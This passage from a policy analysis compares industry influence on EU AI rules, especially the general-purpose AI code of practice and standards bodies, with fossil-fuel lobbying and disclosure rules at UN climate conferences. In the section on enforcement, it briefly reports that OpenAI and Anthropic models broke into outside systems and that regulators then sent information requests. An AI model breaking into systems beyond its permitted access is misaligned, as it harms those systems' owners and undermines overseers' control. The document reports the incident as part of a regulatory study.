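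The companies' power was limited because a provider that refused to sign the code would still have to meet the AI Act's duties by other means. The Commission also promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. But a company that refused gave up less than it would have with a harmonised standard, because following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, as Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

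For its part, the Commission could threaten to give the code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a legal measure that a committee of member-state experts can reject by qualified majority. Nemitz and Oueslati urged it to be ready to do this without the companies' agreement, perhaps with a stricter text. The more believable this threat was, the less leverage companies had from refusing to sign.

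### Who signed

The day after the code was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign it, and OpenAI was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google and OpenAI later signed, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

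Meta refused to sign the code, as it had said it would in February 2025, five months before there was a final text. Its refusal shows that concessions do not always persuade a company to sign. It also suggests that threatening to refuse is more useful to a company that might still sign, since drafters have little reason to change a text for one that has already decided against it.

The code was officially found adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. By summer 2026, the European Commission said that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models had signed the code and were using it to manage systemic risks.

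### The code since enforcement began

For the first year of the rules for general-purpose AI, the Commission could not penalise providers that broke them. The AI Office collected information and held technical discussions with companies about their risk management. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but did not delay these powers.

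Shortly before the change, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work follows the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

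The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than thirty providers received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. One set of questions was about the safety of the most advanced models. The other was about copyright and transparency, and was aimed especially at companies that had not joined the earlier voluntary talks or published summaries of their training data.

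Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A company that did not sign can therefore choose its own methods, but officials still seem to use the code as their reference. If so, softer wording in the code also helps non-signatories such as Meta.

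The AI Office sent further information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside systems during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office acted because it found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Both companies had signed the code. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

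The code's meaning is also still being worked out. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study analyses the wording in light of EU law and practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist. It concentrates on the measure that requires companies to divide up these responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification.

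## Whether access becomes influence, and where the two cases differ

The share of attendees who come from industry varies widely between these forums, and so does what they can do there. The table compares the forums on both. It includes the White House Accord, which has the best evidence of a company changing a text.

| Forum | Industry's share | Closest that company staff get to the decision | Who drafts, votes and signs |
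|---|---|---|---|
| COP30 | About 4% of participants had a tie to fossil fuels | Closed meetings, for those on a government's delegation | Governments negotiate and adopt the text |
| Bletchley summit | A third of the organisations listed | Discussions with ministers | Governments agree the declaration; companies make separate pledges |
| JTC 21 | 55% of identified members, counting consultancies | The working groups that write the drafts | Company staff help draft; national bodies vote, often on the advice of committees with company members |
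| EU code of practice | Model providers were about a tenth of approved organisations | Workshops with the chairs in every round | Independent experts drafted; providers could sign or refuse |
| White House Accord | Six companies and one government | Direct talks with the president and his officials | A chief executive reportedly wrote the first draft; companies signed |

### Why headcount misleads

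The shares are not strictly comparable, because some count people and others count organisations. Even a rough ranking is a poor guide to power. Model providers were a small minority in the code process, but they met the chairs in every round, and the Commission wanted their signatures. One executive with a draft and an invitation to a key lunch was enough to influence the Accord.

The 4% at COP30 also combines people with very different access. About 164 of the people whom KBPO linked to fossil fuels, or about 0.4% of participants, held government badges, which can admit them to closed meetings. How much that share matters depends on which governments they came with, because under consensus an adviser to one government that is willing to object may matter more than a thousand observers.

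In JTC 21, industry's share of the people who write matters most. An officer on one national committee said that five people or fewer did the writing there. If they all worked for companies, industry would control that committee's contributions however many academics were members. But industry's share of the drafters can mislead too. The code's thirteen experts were supposed to have no financial interests, so that share was zero, yet companies still got some of the wording they had asked for.

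Counts taken closer to the decision are more useful. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites two. Industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. High-level members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI that year with industry. These figures show whom officials heard from most, but not whether officials did what industry asked.

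### Whether companies changed climate decisions

To show influence, a study has to compare the result with what would have happened without the companies. This is hard to do for the climate talks. In *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, De Pryck, Viola and colleagues (2025) note that people regularly denounce obstruction at the international level, but researchers have not explored it much.

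The Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. Lund (2013), in *Environmental diplomacy*, compared the influence of business groups and environmental groups on talks to reform it, and found that business groups seem to have had more influence on the outcome. Formal status does not explain the difference, because both took part as non-governmental organisations without a vote. Lund attributed it to structural influence, the weight companies have because governments need them to invest and to carry out policy. A carbon market fails if no company wants to use it, so negotiators had a reason to consider what companies wanted even when no lobbyist was present.

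The negotiation was about a market, where business influence is probably strongest, and the business groups represented other industries as well as fossil fuels, so the result may not hold for a text on phasing out coal. If Lund is right about the cause, companies would keep much of their influence even without conference badges.

Business lobbies do not always push in the same direction. Vormedal (2008), in *The Influence of Business and Industry NGOs*, developed a framework for assessing their influence on the place of carbon capture and storage in the Clean Development Mechanism. (Carbon capture and storage means trapping carbon dioxide and storing it underground.) Vormedal's dissertation, *States and Markets in Global Environmental Governance* (2011), used interviews, observation and documents to follow business lobbying in the UN talks and in US politics. In the early 1990s the dominant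 lobbies opposed limits on emissions. Many had begun to give up that opposition by around 2000, and by 2008 some were pushing for regulation.

Vormedal argues that companies change sides when regulation looks likely anyway, when existing rules burden some competitors more than others, or when new markets open up. Once enough companies have changed sides, which Vormedal calls a tipping point, political progress becomes easier. The dissertation concludes only that this account is plausible and should be treated with caution, because Vormedal developed it from the same cases it explains. It is still a reason not to assume that every company delegate at a COP is there to weaken the text.

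Campaign groups make much stronger claims. Transparency International's *Fossil fuel interests are undermining UN climate negotiations* concludes that industry influences the talks at every stage, from the founding rules to the language negotiated at each COP. It draws on 39 interviews with negotiators, observers and researchers, and on field observation at COP29 and the 2025 mid-year talks in Bonn. People in the room are good witnesses to who proposed a phrase, but they are less able to say whether the government concerned would have wanted it anyway.

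Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists attend UN climate talks more than 7000 times* says that Shell has boasted of influencing the outcome of COP21, which produced the Paris Agreement. This boast is better evidence of influence than an attendance figure because it concerns the outcome, but a company may exaggerate its own importance. A dated proposal from Shell that matched later treaty text would be better evidence.

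### The rival explanation: governments that object

Oil-producing states can block a text without help from lobbyists. According to CSSN's *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), Saudi Arabia has tried to slow the UN climate talks since they began in the 1990s, and its envoys are among the most active across all parts of the negotiations. Depledge (2008) had already studied the subject in *Striving for No*.

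De Pryck and colleagues describe how this works:

- In the Kyoto talks, Saudi Arabia, Iran and other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, opposed any mention of taxes on carbon dioxide, energy or oil.
- Before the Paris Agreement, oil exporters resisted any long-term goal with the word "carbon" in it, including "decarbonization" and "carbon neutrality".
- Saudi Arabia made progress on adaptation, which many poorer countries badly wanted, conditional on talks about the economic harm that climate policy might do to countries like itself.
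- Delegates from OPEC countries chaired the G77, the largest group of developing countries, in six of the eleven years from 1994 to 2004.

All of these tactics use rights that belong to governments, as do the best-known fights over wording. At COP26 in 2021, the text on coal changed from a "phaseout" to a "phasedown". The opponents of the stronger word included India and China, which both depend heavily on coal, so national interest is enough to explain their position.

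COP31 fits this pattern as well: Chatterjee and Kung and Carbon Brief both describe a cover decision that failed because blocs of governments disagreed.

UN officials have similarly said that member states mainly drive the talks and would have to start and approve any substantial change. Inside Climate News' *The Fossil Fuel Industry Continues to Exert Undue Influence Over COP29* points out that such a change would need the agreement of Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States.

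But this explanation does not absolve the companies, because they also lobby governments at home. De Pryck and colleagues cite research finding that fossil-fuel and related interests helped keep Australia and the United States behind on climate policy and helped weaken German leadership. In a country whose government owns the oil company, the state's interest may be impossible to separate from the industry's. Much of the industry's influence may therefore come before a COP opens, when governments settle their positions.

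Carbon capture shows how hard it is to separate industry's influence from that of governments. The American Petroleum Institute, the largest US oil and gas association, told Fortune (2021) that its two delegates at COP26 were non-voting observers who had come to promote carbon capture and hydrogen. Saudi Arabia also promotes carbon capture. De Pryck and colleagues report that it made seven recorded attempts to add the word "unabated" to passages about cutting emissions in the latest assessment by the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change. A call to end "unabated" fossil-fuel use leaves room for fuels burned with carbon capture. When the word appears in a COP decision, readers cannot tell from the text whether a company or a government got it there.

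On this evidence, business groups have probably changed some climate decisions, especially on carbon markets. It is much less likely that the fossil-fuel delegates at a COP decide whether the final text names fossil fuels, because several governments would object to naming them even if those delegates were absent.

### Studies of influence on AI policy

For their 2024 study, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 about how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI. One interview was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. Most were in the United States, with three from EU organisations and one from Britain. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups.

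The researchers showed interviewees a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The most common answers were:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, events and other direct lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing research through funding, jobs or computing power |
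| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Using the prestige of executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing policy through the press |

Most of these channels would not show up on a list of participants. Agenda-setting often happens before a draft exists. Some interviewees worried that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, would set the agenda for regulation. California's later law on safety frameworks is consistent with that worry, but a legislator might also choose this approach because it is sensible and already exists.

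Only one expert mentioned procedural obstruction, suggesting that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. This matches the undocumented suspicion in JTC 21 about the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001.

The study provides more evidence about how influence might work than about how much there is. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies' own account is missing. The list used to prompt interviewees may also have affected which channels they named. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many were concerned about the industry's influence.

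*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) covers the European and international forums more directly. The researchers listed 27 patterns of corporate capture from research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles about the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. They found 249 instances. The most common types were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour.

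The 249 instances are passages that fit a pattern, not cases in which a rule came out differently. A chief executive's remark that regulation stifles innovation may count even if every official ignores it. Breaking a copyright law is also different from influencing how it is written. The study gives good evidence that companies use these arguments and tactics, but it does not measure how often they work.

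Other papers mention the code of practice only briefly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that industry participation significantly shaped the code. It cites Nemitz and Oueslati's article on US companies and the code, so its judgement may not be independent of theirs.

### Other causes of the changes to the code

US government pressure on the EU is the most obvious alternative explanation to company lobbying. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that American advocacy for deregulation influenced the EU's priorities in carrying out the AI Act. The EU was also moving toward deregulation itself. According to Birhane and colleagues, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen first called for "simplification" and then, in October 2025, explicitly for deregulation.

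The dates rule out some simple explanations for the changes to the code. Von der Leyen's call for deregulation came three months after the Commission published the code, so it cannot have caused any of them, though the mood behind it may have. President Trump's tariff threat of February 2025 came between the second and third drafts, so it could have affected the softer wording on datasets, which first appeared in the third. The weaker category for some risks was already in the second draft, published a month before Trump took office. If the chairs moved discrimination into that category in December, as one of the two published accounts has it, the tariff threat did not cause the move.

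The final text dropped the measure on datasets, partly restored the protection against discrimination and kept independent outside evaluators, which an industry paper had opposed. General pressure to deregulate would probably have softened most of the code, so it looks more as if the chairs considered each provision separately, under pressure from several sides.

American pressure may have mattered most because it made the companies' signatures more valuable to the Commission. If the Commission feared a trade dispute, it had more reason to avoid a public refusal by several large US firms. In that case, Washington's influence on the code can't be fully separated from the companies', because each made the other more persuasive. Companies may also have encouraged the US government to object. Mark Zuckerberg's part in the Accord shows that a chief executive can reach the president, but not that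 any company asked for the American letter about the code.

### What evidence could separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be the minutes of the provider workshops and the unpublished versions of the code from between March and July 2025. Together they would show whether a passage changed soon after a company objected to it, and what reason the chairs gave. Notes on the Commission's contacts with the US government would allow the same check for political pressure. If the chairs had decided on a change before either the companies or the US government raised the point, company influence and political pressure would both be less likely explanations.

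Researchers could also compare provisions. Lobbying would be the better explanation if provisions were softened as the companies had requested, even where the US government had shown no interest. Political pressure would be the better explanation if the softening followed US government complaints where companies had asked for nothing. The comparison would have to include failed requests, because counting only successful ones would exaggerate the companies' influence.

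The unsigned industry paper on the second draft allows a very small version of this test. Its requests on datasets and performance indicators succeeded, but those on outside assessment mostly failed, and the Center for Democracy and Technology did not get what it wanted on discrimination. This suggests that industry did better than at least one of its critics, but these requests are far too few to settle the matter, and some may have succeeded simply because they were reasonable.

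For climate, the equivalent evidence would be a comparison of governments' negotiating instructions before a COP with what they argued for at the conference. It would also help to compare a country's positions in years when it did and did not bring industry guests. European governments reportedly brought fewer fossil-fuel lobbyists to COP31, where the EU held out for a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. But public pressure at home could explain both the smaller number of lobbyists and the EU's position, and this is only one conference.

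### Differences that matter for remedies

Phasing out fossil fuels would end the main business of most oil companies, whereas AI rules mostly affect how a company makes its product. A developer has to document and test a model and follow copyright law, but can then sell it. An AI company can therefore want a rule to work, for example because customers will trust a tested model, while an oil company can hardly want its market to disappear. Excluding an industry is easier to justify when its survival depends on the policy failing, which is also the argument behind the tobacco treaty.

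The difference is smaller for some decisions. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay above a threshold could block a product, so a company with a model close to the threshold has a strong interest in where it is set. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected that an agency's reading of a single line of law could decide whether a company stays in business. In climate policy, a rule that allows fossil fuels with carbon capture would let some oil companies keep selling them. The conflict of interest therefore depends on the provision as well as the industry.

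AI companies also know things that regulators do not. Climate negotiators can get the basic science from the IPCC, and although governments argue over its summaries line by line, they do not need oil companies to explain the effects of carbon dioxide. Regulators have no equally independent source on what an unreleased AI model can do. Academic researchers could be one, but many depend on companies for the computing power they need to study large models.

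Because of this knowledge gap, excluding companies means losing expertise, but relying on them is risky. *Law Proofing the Future* says capture is more likely where innovation is fast, information is unequal and resources are concentrated, all of which are true of AI. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies withhold information about their models and data while giving officials favourable examples of responsible use. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies over technical detail to arguing with the military over its own statistics.

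Officials can narrow the gap in knowledge by compelling companies to provide information. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models. This lets the EU draw on some of industry's knowledge without giving companies a part in writing the rules, though officials still need enough expertise to understand what they receive.

A few firms dominate AI, most of them American. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) asked experts, over successive rounds of questions, about the future of European AI policy. Asked about the most important gaps in the EU's approach, 55% pointed to the concentration of power in the largest US-based AI companies, and 45% to the lack of ways for citizens to take part, which was among the next most common answers. The experts also strongly disagreed with continuing to rely on industry self-regulation through standards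 and codes. These findings measure expert opinion, not what the companies have done with their power.

Some remedies should be easier in AI governance because fewer companies are involved. Officials could easily disclose every meeting with the half-dozen largest developers, whereas hundreds of companies and associations represent fossil-fuel interests at a COP. But each large developer also has more leverage, because its refusal to sign a voluntary text is conspicuous.

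The two industries also need different things from governments. COP decisions require consensus, so an oil company can rely on one friendly government to block them. The EU, however, can adopt binding AI rules without the agreement of the United States or any company. An AI company that wants a weaker rule in Europe therefore has to change the text, delay it or make officials reluctant to enforce it. This makes drafting more important for AI rules than at a COP.

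Some AI companies ask for regulation, and the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues gave several explanations for this. Some companies may sincerely want to protect the public. Others may see a political advantage in supporting rules when a competitor is behaving badly, or may want the law to require what they already do so that rivals bear the same cost. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation much less in private than they do in public.

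Most interviewees were more concerned about weak rules, or none at all, than about strict rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed the effect on competition, and one of them said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Another said in early 2024 that developers had not yet turned AI into a commercial success and so had little to protect. That argument is weaker now that several developers run large businesses.

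Corporate support for regulation does not clearly distinguish AI from climate, since Vormedal found that many business lobbies also came to support climate rules. In both fields, it is more useful to ask which rule a company supports and whether it says the same thing in private. Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve commercial interests. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* describes companies that warn of capture in order to oppose regulation altogether. A small developer that criticizes a licensing rule as favoring the largest firms may be right, but it also benefits if the rule fails.

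### The case against the analogy and the case for it

The best argument against the analogy is that the toughest climate remedy, keeping the industry out, addresses a conflict that most AI rules do not create. A government can decide to use less coal without the coal industry's help, but it would find it much harder to write a good test for an AI model without anyone who had built one. The climate evidence is also weaker than campaigners suggest, because states account for much of the obstruction and companies have influence even when they do not attend. AI governance could copy a remedy that has not been shown to work in climate talks and lose technical knowledge as a result.

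The best argument for the comparison is that the industries do not have to be alike. Capture requires only a company that gains from a weaker rule and officials who listen to it without being able to check what it tells them. Both conditions hold for AI companies, which are also more directly involved in drafting than most fossil-fuel companies are. Their employees write parts of European standards, and their representatives discussed drafts of the code with its chairs in closed workshops. If oil-company observers are a reasonable concern even though they cannot enter the small drafting meetings at a COP, AI company staff who help with drafting are a greater one.

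The climate analogy is stronger where companies work on a text out of public view, as in the provider workshops and JTC 21. It is weaker as an argument for excluding companies from a whole forum, because much of what they know is useful and most AI rules leave them free to sell their product. It is less clear whether the analogy holds for decisions on danger thresholds, or on whether a company has met its own. Officials need the developer's evidence to make these decisions, but the developer may have as much to lose as an oil company facing a phase-out.

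## Disclosure rules

The UNFCCC introduced disclosure rules in two rounds, before COP28 in 2023 and COP30 in 2025. Only part of what it asks is compulsory.

### What the UNFCCC asks

Since COP28, everyone who registers for a COP has had to state an affiliation, which the secretariat publishes in the list of participants. According to Inside Climate News' *UN Adds New Disclosure Requirements For Upcoming COP28* (2023), the form also asks about people's relationship to the body they represent, such as whether they are employees or board members. The Journal reported that people can skip this question, but the list then describes them as having "declined to disclose". The secretariat had hoped to do more before COP28 but ran out of time. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *UN Climate treaty participants required to disclose industry ties* (2023), campaigners pointed out that participants did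 not have to disclose who was paying for them to attend or whether they had other links to the fossil-fuel industry.

The 2025 changes dealt with the first of these gaps, at least for some participants. UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process* describes the changes and confirms that the 2023 questions still apply to everyone.

| Question | Since | Who must or may answer | Can they decline? |
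|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | COP28 | Everyone | No |
| Relationship to the nominating body | COP28 | Everyone | Yes, and the list shows it |
| Type of home organisation | COP30 | Observers and global climate action badges | Official sources differ |
| Immediate source of funding, and type of funder | COP30 | Observers and global climate action badges | Yes, and the list shows it |
| Alignment with the climate treaties | COP30 | Observers and global climate action badges | Yes, and the list shows it |

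Global climate action badges are for people taking part in the conference's programme on climate work by companies, cities and others outside national government. The UNFCCC handbook for COP30 says participants must specify the type of their home organisation, but the secretariat's web page lists this among the questions they may decline to answer.

Observers can decline to answer the funding question without breaking any rule, but several reports wrongly describe the question as compulsory. The Independent wrote that the new rules compelled non-government participants to state their funding sources. Kick Big Polluters Out's *UN climate regime responds to civil society pressure* (2025) says more accurately that participants are "expected to" answer, though some of the campaigners it quotes speak of a requirement.

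The funding question is also narrow, because it covers only the immediate source of the money for attending that one conference. If an oil company pays a large yearly fee to a trade association, and the association buys a university researcher's plane ticket, the researcher can truthfully name only the association. When a company pays for its own employee's travel, the answer adds nothing to the employee's stated affiliation. The question is most useful for people who seem unconnected to the industry. Pascoe Sabido of Corporate Europe Observatory had them in mind when he welcomed the change, saying that lobbyists had got in by partnering with universities and impersonating NGOs.

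The declaration of alignment requires even less. Observers confirm that their participation is in line with the objective of the climate convention and with the goals and principles of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Myriam Douo of the campaign group Oil Change International said that no oil executive could credibly claim this while continuing to drill. An executive who believes in carbon capture might disagree and sign in good faith. The declaration includes no test to settle the matter, so it may be useful mainly because journalists can question signatories about it.

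The secretariat seems to have added no new questions for COP31. In UNFCCC's *Notification to Parties and observer States* (2026), it told governments that the list would again give each participant's affiliation and relationship to the nominating body. In June 2026, the mid-year talks in Bonn had included the first open dialogue on integrity in the UNFCCC process, which covered conflicts of interest among other subjects. Two days later, in a statement published as Demand Climate Justice's *SB64 Intervention* (2026), two networks of environmental groups asked governments to extend the observer questions to Party and overflow badges and to make answers mandatory.

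The draft conclusions of the Bonn talks, UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), contain neither change. They ask governments to check their delegates' registrations, including those of overflow guests, and to nominate only "legally qualified" representatives. That phrase seems to concern a delegate's right to represent a country, and has little to do with who pays the delegate.

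### What the rules have achieved

Higher attendance explains part of the jump in KBPO's count from 636 lobbyists at COP27 to 2,456 at COP28, the first conference under the 2023 rule. The secretariat's background note for the Bonn talks, also called *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), gives figures that add up to 35,254 people on Party, overflow and observer badges at COP27 and 61,841 at COP28, an increase of about 75%. If the number of lobbyists had grown at the same rate, KBPO would have found about 1,120. The number of people on overflow badges, which the industry often uses, grew to about two and a half times its COP27 level, but even at that rate the count would have reached only about 1,590.

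Growth in attendance does not explain roughly 870 of the lobbyists at COP28, over a third of the total. Better data probably accounts for many of them, but the industry may also have sent more lobbyists than usual because the conference was in an oil-exporting country.

Fuller participant lists have improved the data too, alongside the affiliation rule. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) notes that recent lists name everyone except support staff, whereas earlier COPs typically had thousands of unnamed overflow participants. Publishing those names is simpler than asking new questions, and the answers would be of little use without them.

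Once names and employers are public, outsiders can also match them with other data. Kick Big Polluters Out compared the COP31 list with a database of bank lending and found that the list included 30 of the 100 banks that lend most to the fossil-fuel industry. Those banks provided the industry with more than $2.2 trillion between 2021 and 2025, a figure that would not appear on any registration form.

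Campaigners have used the fuller lists to pressure governments. Sabido (2026), in *EU governments at COP31*, counts 132 fossil-fuel lobbyists in the delegations of EU governments and the European Commission at COP28, 116 at COP29 and 84 at COP30, and partly credits campaigning for the fall. That is a 36% drop, but the number of people on Party and overflow badges from all countries fell by more than 60% between COP28 and COP30, according to the secretariat's figures.

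The Commission gave the industry five places at COP28 and none at the next two conferences, which is better evidence that publicity can work. By contrast, Italy brought 50 fossil-fuel representatives to COP31, up from 12 the year before, according to a count cited in *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026).

Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30* reports that 54% of national delegates at the conference had a missing or vague affiliation. It adds that several countries, including Russia, Tanzania, South Africa and Mexico, disclosed no affiliation for any of their delegates on Party badges.

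Some of those delegates may have named an employer elsewhere on the form. The figure also can't show that disclosure got worse after COP29, because Transparency International's earlier figure of about 15% covered all participants and did not count vague answers.

Still, people can evidently complete the form without disclosing much. In its description of the rules, the secretariat mentions no check on whether answers are true, and the only consequence it gives for declining a question is an entry in the list. There seems to be no published count of how many observers have answered the funding question, so the effect of that question is unknown.

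### Who does not have to say who pays

KBPO's figures for COP31 give a rough idea of how many industry delegates the funding question misses. The question applied only to the 203 delegates on NGO badges, about 41% of the 501 in KBPO's count, and any of them could decline to answer it.

The gap grew at COP31 because Turkey invited so many guests. Carbon Brief found more than 14,000 host-country guests on the provisional list, compared with about 1,000 at COP30. These guests and the more than 34,000 people on Party and overflow badges made up over half of the 92,934 people registered to attend in person.

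As a result, the UNFCCC asks observers about their funding but does not ask company employees on government delegations, who have more access, including to closed meetings. Transparency International welcomed the 2025 changes but criticized this gap, noting that state delegates often conceal their affiliations. Renato Morgado of its Brazilian branch said that Brazil had invited the public to apply to join its COP30 delegation without any mechanism for managing or disclosing conflicts of interest.

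The secretariat holds that governments alone decide who is in their delegations. This is a good reason not to let UN officials reject a delegate, but a weaker reason not to ask who pays for one, because the 2023 rule already asks government delegates for their affiliation. That rule came out of the secretariat's internal review, and the secretariat has authority over procedures and logistics, so it might be able to add a funding question in the same way. However, the blank entries from several delegations suggest that it would struggle to get answers.

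### What disclosure would show at the AI forums

If the British government had asked the UNFCCC's questions, its list for the Bletchley summit would have named the attendees, their employers and whoever paid for their trips. Readers could then have seen more easily that Cohere for AI belonged to an AI developer.

The UNFCCC's question about who pays for a participant's attendance would miss many relevant financial ties at AI forums. A professor whose university buys the train ticket can truthfully name the university, even if an AI developer supplies the computing power for the professor's research. A better question would cover jobs, shares, grants and computing credits over several years. Many medical journals already ask authors about their financial ties over the previous three years.

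A single list for a whole summit would also not show who attended which session. For example, the host would have needed to publish attendance by session to show who was present on the day Modi spoke in New Delhi. Switzerland could do this for the Geneva summit in 2027.

At a state dinner, Mark Zuckerberg had a conversation about what became of the White House Accord. No attendance list would have recorded that conversation, and American lobbying law might not have revealed it either. Under that law, employees count as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months, which few chief executives do.

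Disclosure would help more at JTC 21, where outsiders cannot tell whether industry has a majority. A public register listing each expert's employer, and any consultant's clients, would settle the question. It might also have revealed that experts from seven countries shared a line manager.

A register would not show who wrote which clause, and it would leave out the people who drafted the ISO and IEC texts that JTC 21 borrows from. CEN and CENELEC could fill the first gap, without releasing the draft, by publishing who proposed each significant change, which clause it affected and whether the working group accepted it.

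For the code of practice, participants' affiliations were better known than what happened in the meetings. Prompt publication of minutes from the provider workshops would have let other participants see which company objected to which measure and reply while the text could still be changed. Minutes released after the code's publication would help researchers, but would come too late for those participants to respond. Companies might speak less freely if they knew their remarks would be published, which would be a loss when they were describing security weaknesses. The AI Office could remove details of those weaknesses and still publish a company's request for softer wording.

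Even full minutes would not have recorded the papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states, or any private threat not to sign.

### Disclosure that AI companies already face

The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission run the EU Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that try to influence EU policy. Joining is voluntary, but a company's lobbyists generally cannot meet commissioners or senior officials unless the company is registered. Registered companies estimate their annual spending on EU lobbying and list the laws and policies they try to influence. Consultancies also name their clients, and non-commercial groups give their main sources of funding.

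Since 2014, Commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. In 2025 the Commission extended this rule to its other managers. Each entry gives the date, the organisations present and the subject. Researchers can use such records to see whom officials hear from.

The register is stronger than the UNFCCC's form because it covers a whole year of lobbying instead of one trip, and because a company that refuses to register may lose the meeting it wanted. But it has gaps where much of the detail of AI rules is written. The code's chairs were outside experts, so the rule on officials' meetings did not cover their conversations with companies. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own confidentiality rules, and national law governs the lobbying of national ministries.

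German law requires lobbyists to upload important position papers to the country's lobby register, where the unsigned industry paper on the code's second draft appeared. Even a complete attendance list would not have shown the requests in that paper. For finding out whether lobbying changed a text, a rule that reveals companies' written requests is probably more useful than one that reveals their travel funding.

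The General Assembly created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the same resolution as the Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must declare any potential financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest. No more than two members may have the same affiliation. The declarations cover fewer people than a summit's participant list, but those people write the scientific assessment and so have more influence over a text.

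A panel member who declares shares in a developer still has a conflict of interest, so somebody has to decide whether that member should work on a chapter about the company's models. Outsiders can judge such decisions only if the UN publishes both the declarations and what it did about them.

### Privacy, legitimacy and the other remedies

Some people have good reasons not to reveal who funds them. A campaigner from a country that punishes groups for taking foreign money could get into trouble at home for answering honestly. The UNFCCC's opt-out protects such people, but it also protects a lobbyist who just prefers not to say, and both appear the same way on the list. It would be better to let people at risk answer the secretariat in confidence and expect everyone else to answer publicly.

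Privacy is a weaker objection to publishing an attendee's employer when the attendee is paid to be there. The EU's Court of Justice has considered a similar problem twice. In *Bavarian Lager* (2010), a beer importer wanted the names of everyone at a meeting between officials and industry representatives. The Court let the Commission withhold the names of people who had not agreed to publication, because the importer had not shown why it needed them. In *ClientEarth* (2015), two NGOs asked which outside experts had made which comments on draft guidance from the EU's food safety agency. The Court ruled for the NGOs because they needed the names to check the experts' impartiality and had pointed to evidence of industry ties.

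These judgments suggest that data protection law does not forbid publishing the affiliations of JTC 21's experts if there is a specific reason for it. However, the judgments concern documents that EU bodies hold, and the Commission says it has no list of those affiliations.

Another objection is that disclosure makes industry access look respectable. Rachitaa Gupta of the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice, quoted by Anderson, argues that letting polluters influence COP31 gives them legitimacy to continue with business as usual. An oil company that has answered every question and signed the declaration of alignment could present its attendance as approved. Governments that do not want to exclude anyone could also offer disclosure instead.

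Experience at the climate conferences partly supports this worry. Three years after the first rule, the UNFCCC still has no general conflict-of-interest policy, and disclosure of funding remains voluntary. But the argument continued after the first rule, with the funding question coming two years later and the open dialogue on integrity a year after that. Many campaigners regard disclosure as a first step. Tasneem Essop of Climate Action Network said that it would not stop companies from lobbying or making deals, but that it proved the rules could change.

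The other remedies also depend on disclosure. A government that wants to keep oil-company staff off its delegation has to know who employs its guests, and an AI Office that wants to balance model providers with independent critics has to know which academics the providers fund. But at present, a lobbyist who answers honestly risks little more than bad publicity. If lobbyists could lose a badge or a place in a workshop because of their answers, more people would have a reason to hide their ties, and officials would have to check what they were told.

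## Firewalls and conflict-of-interest rules

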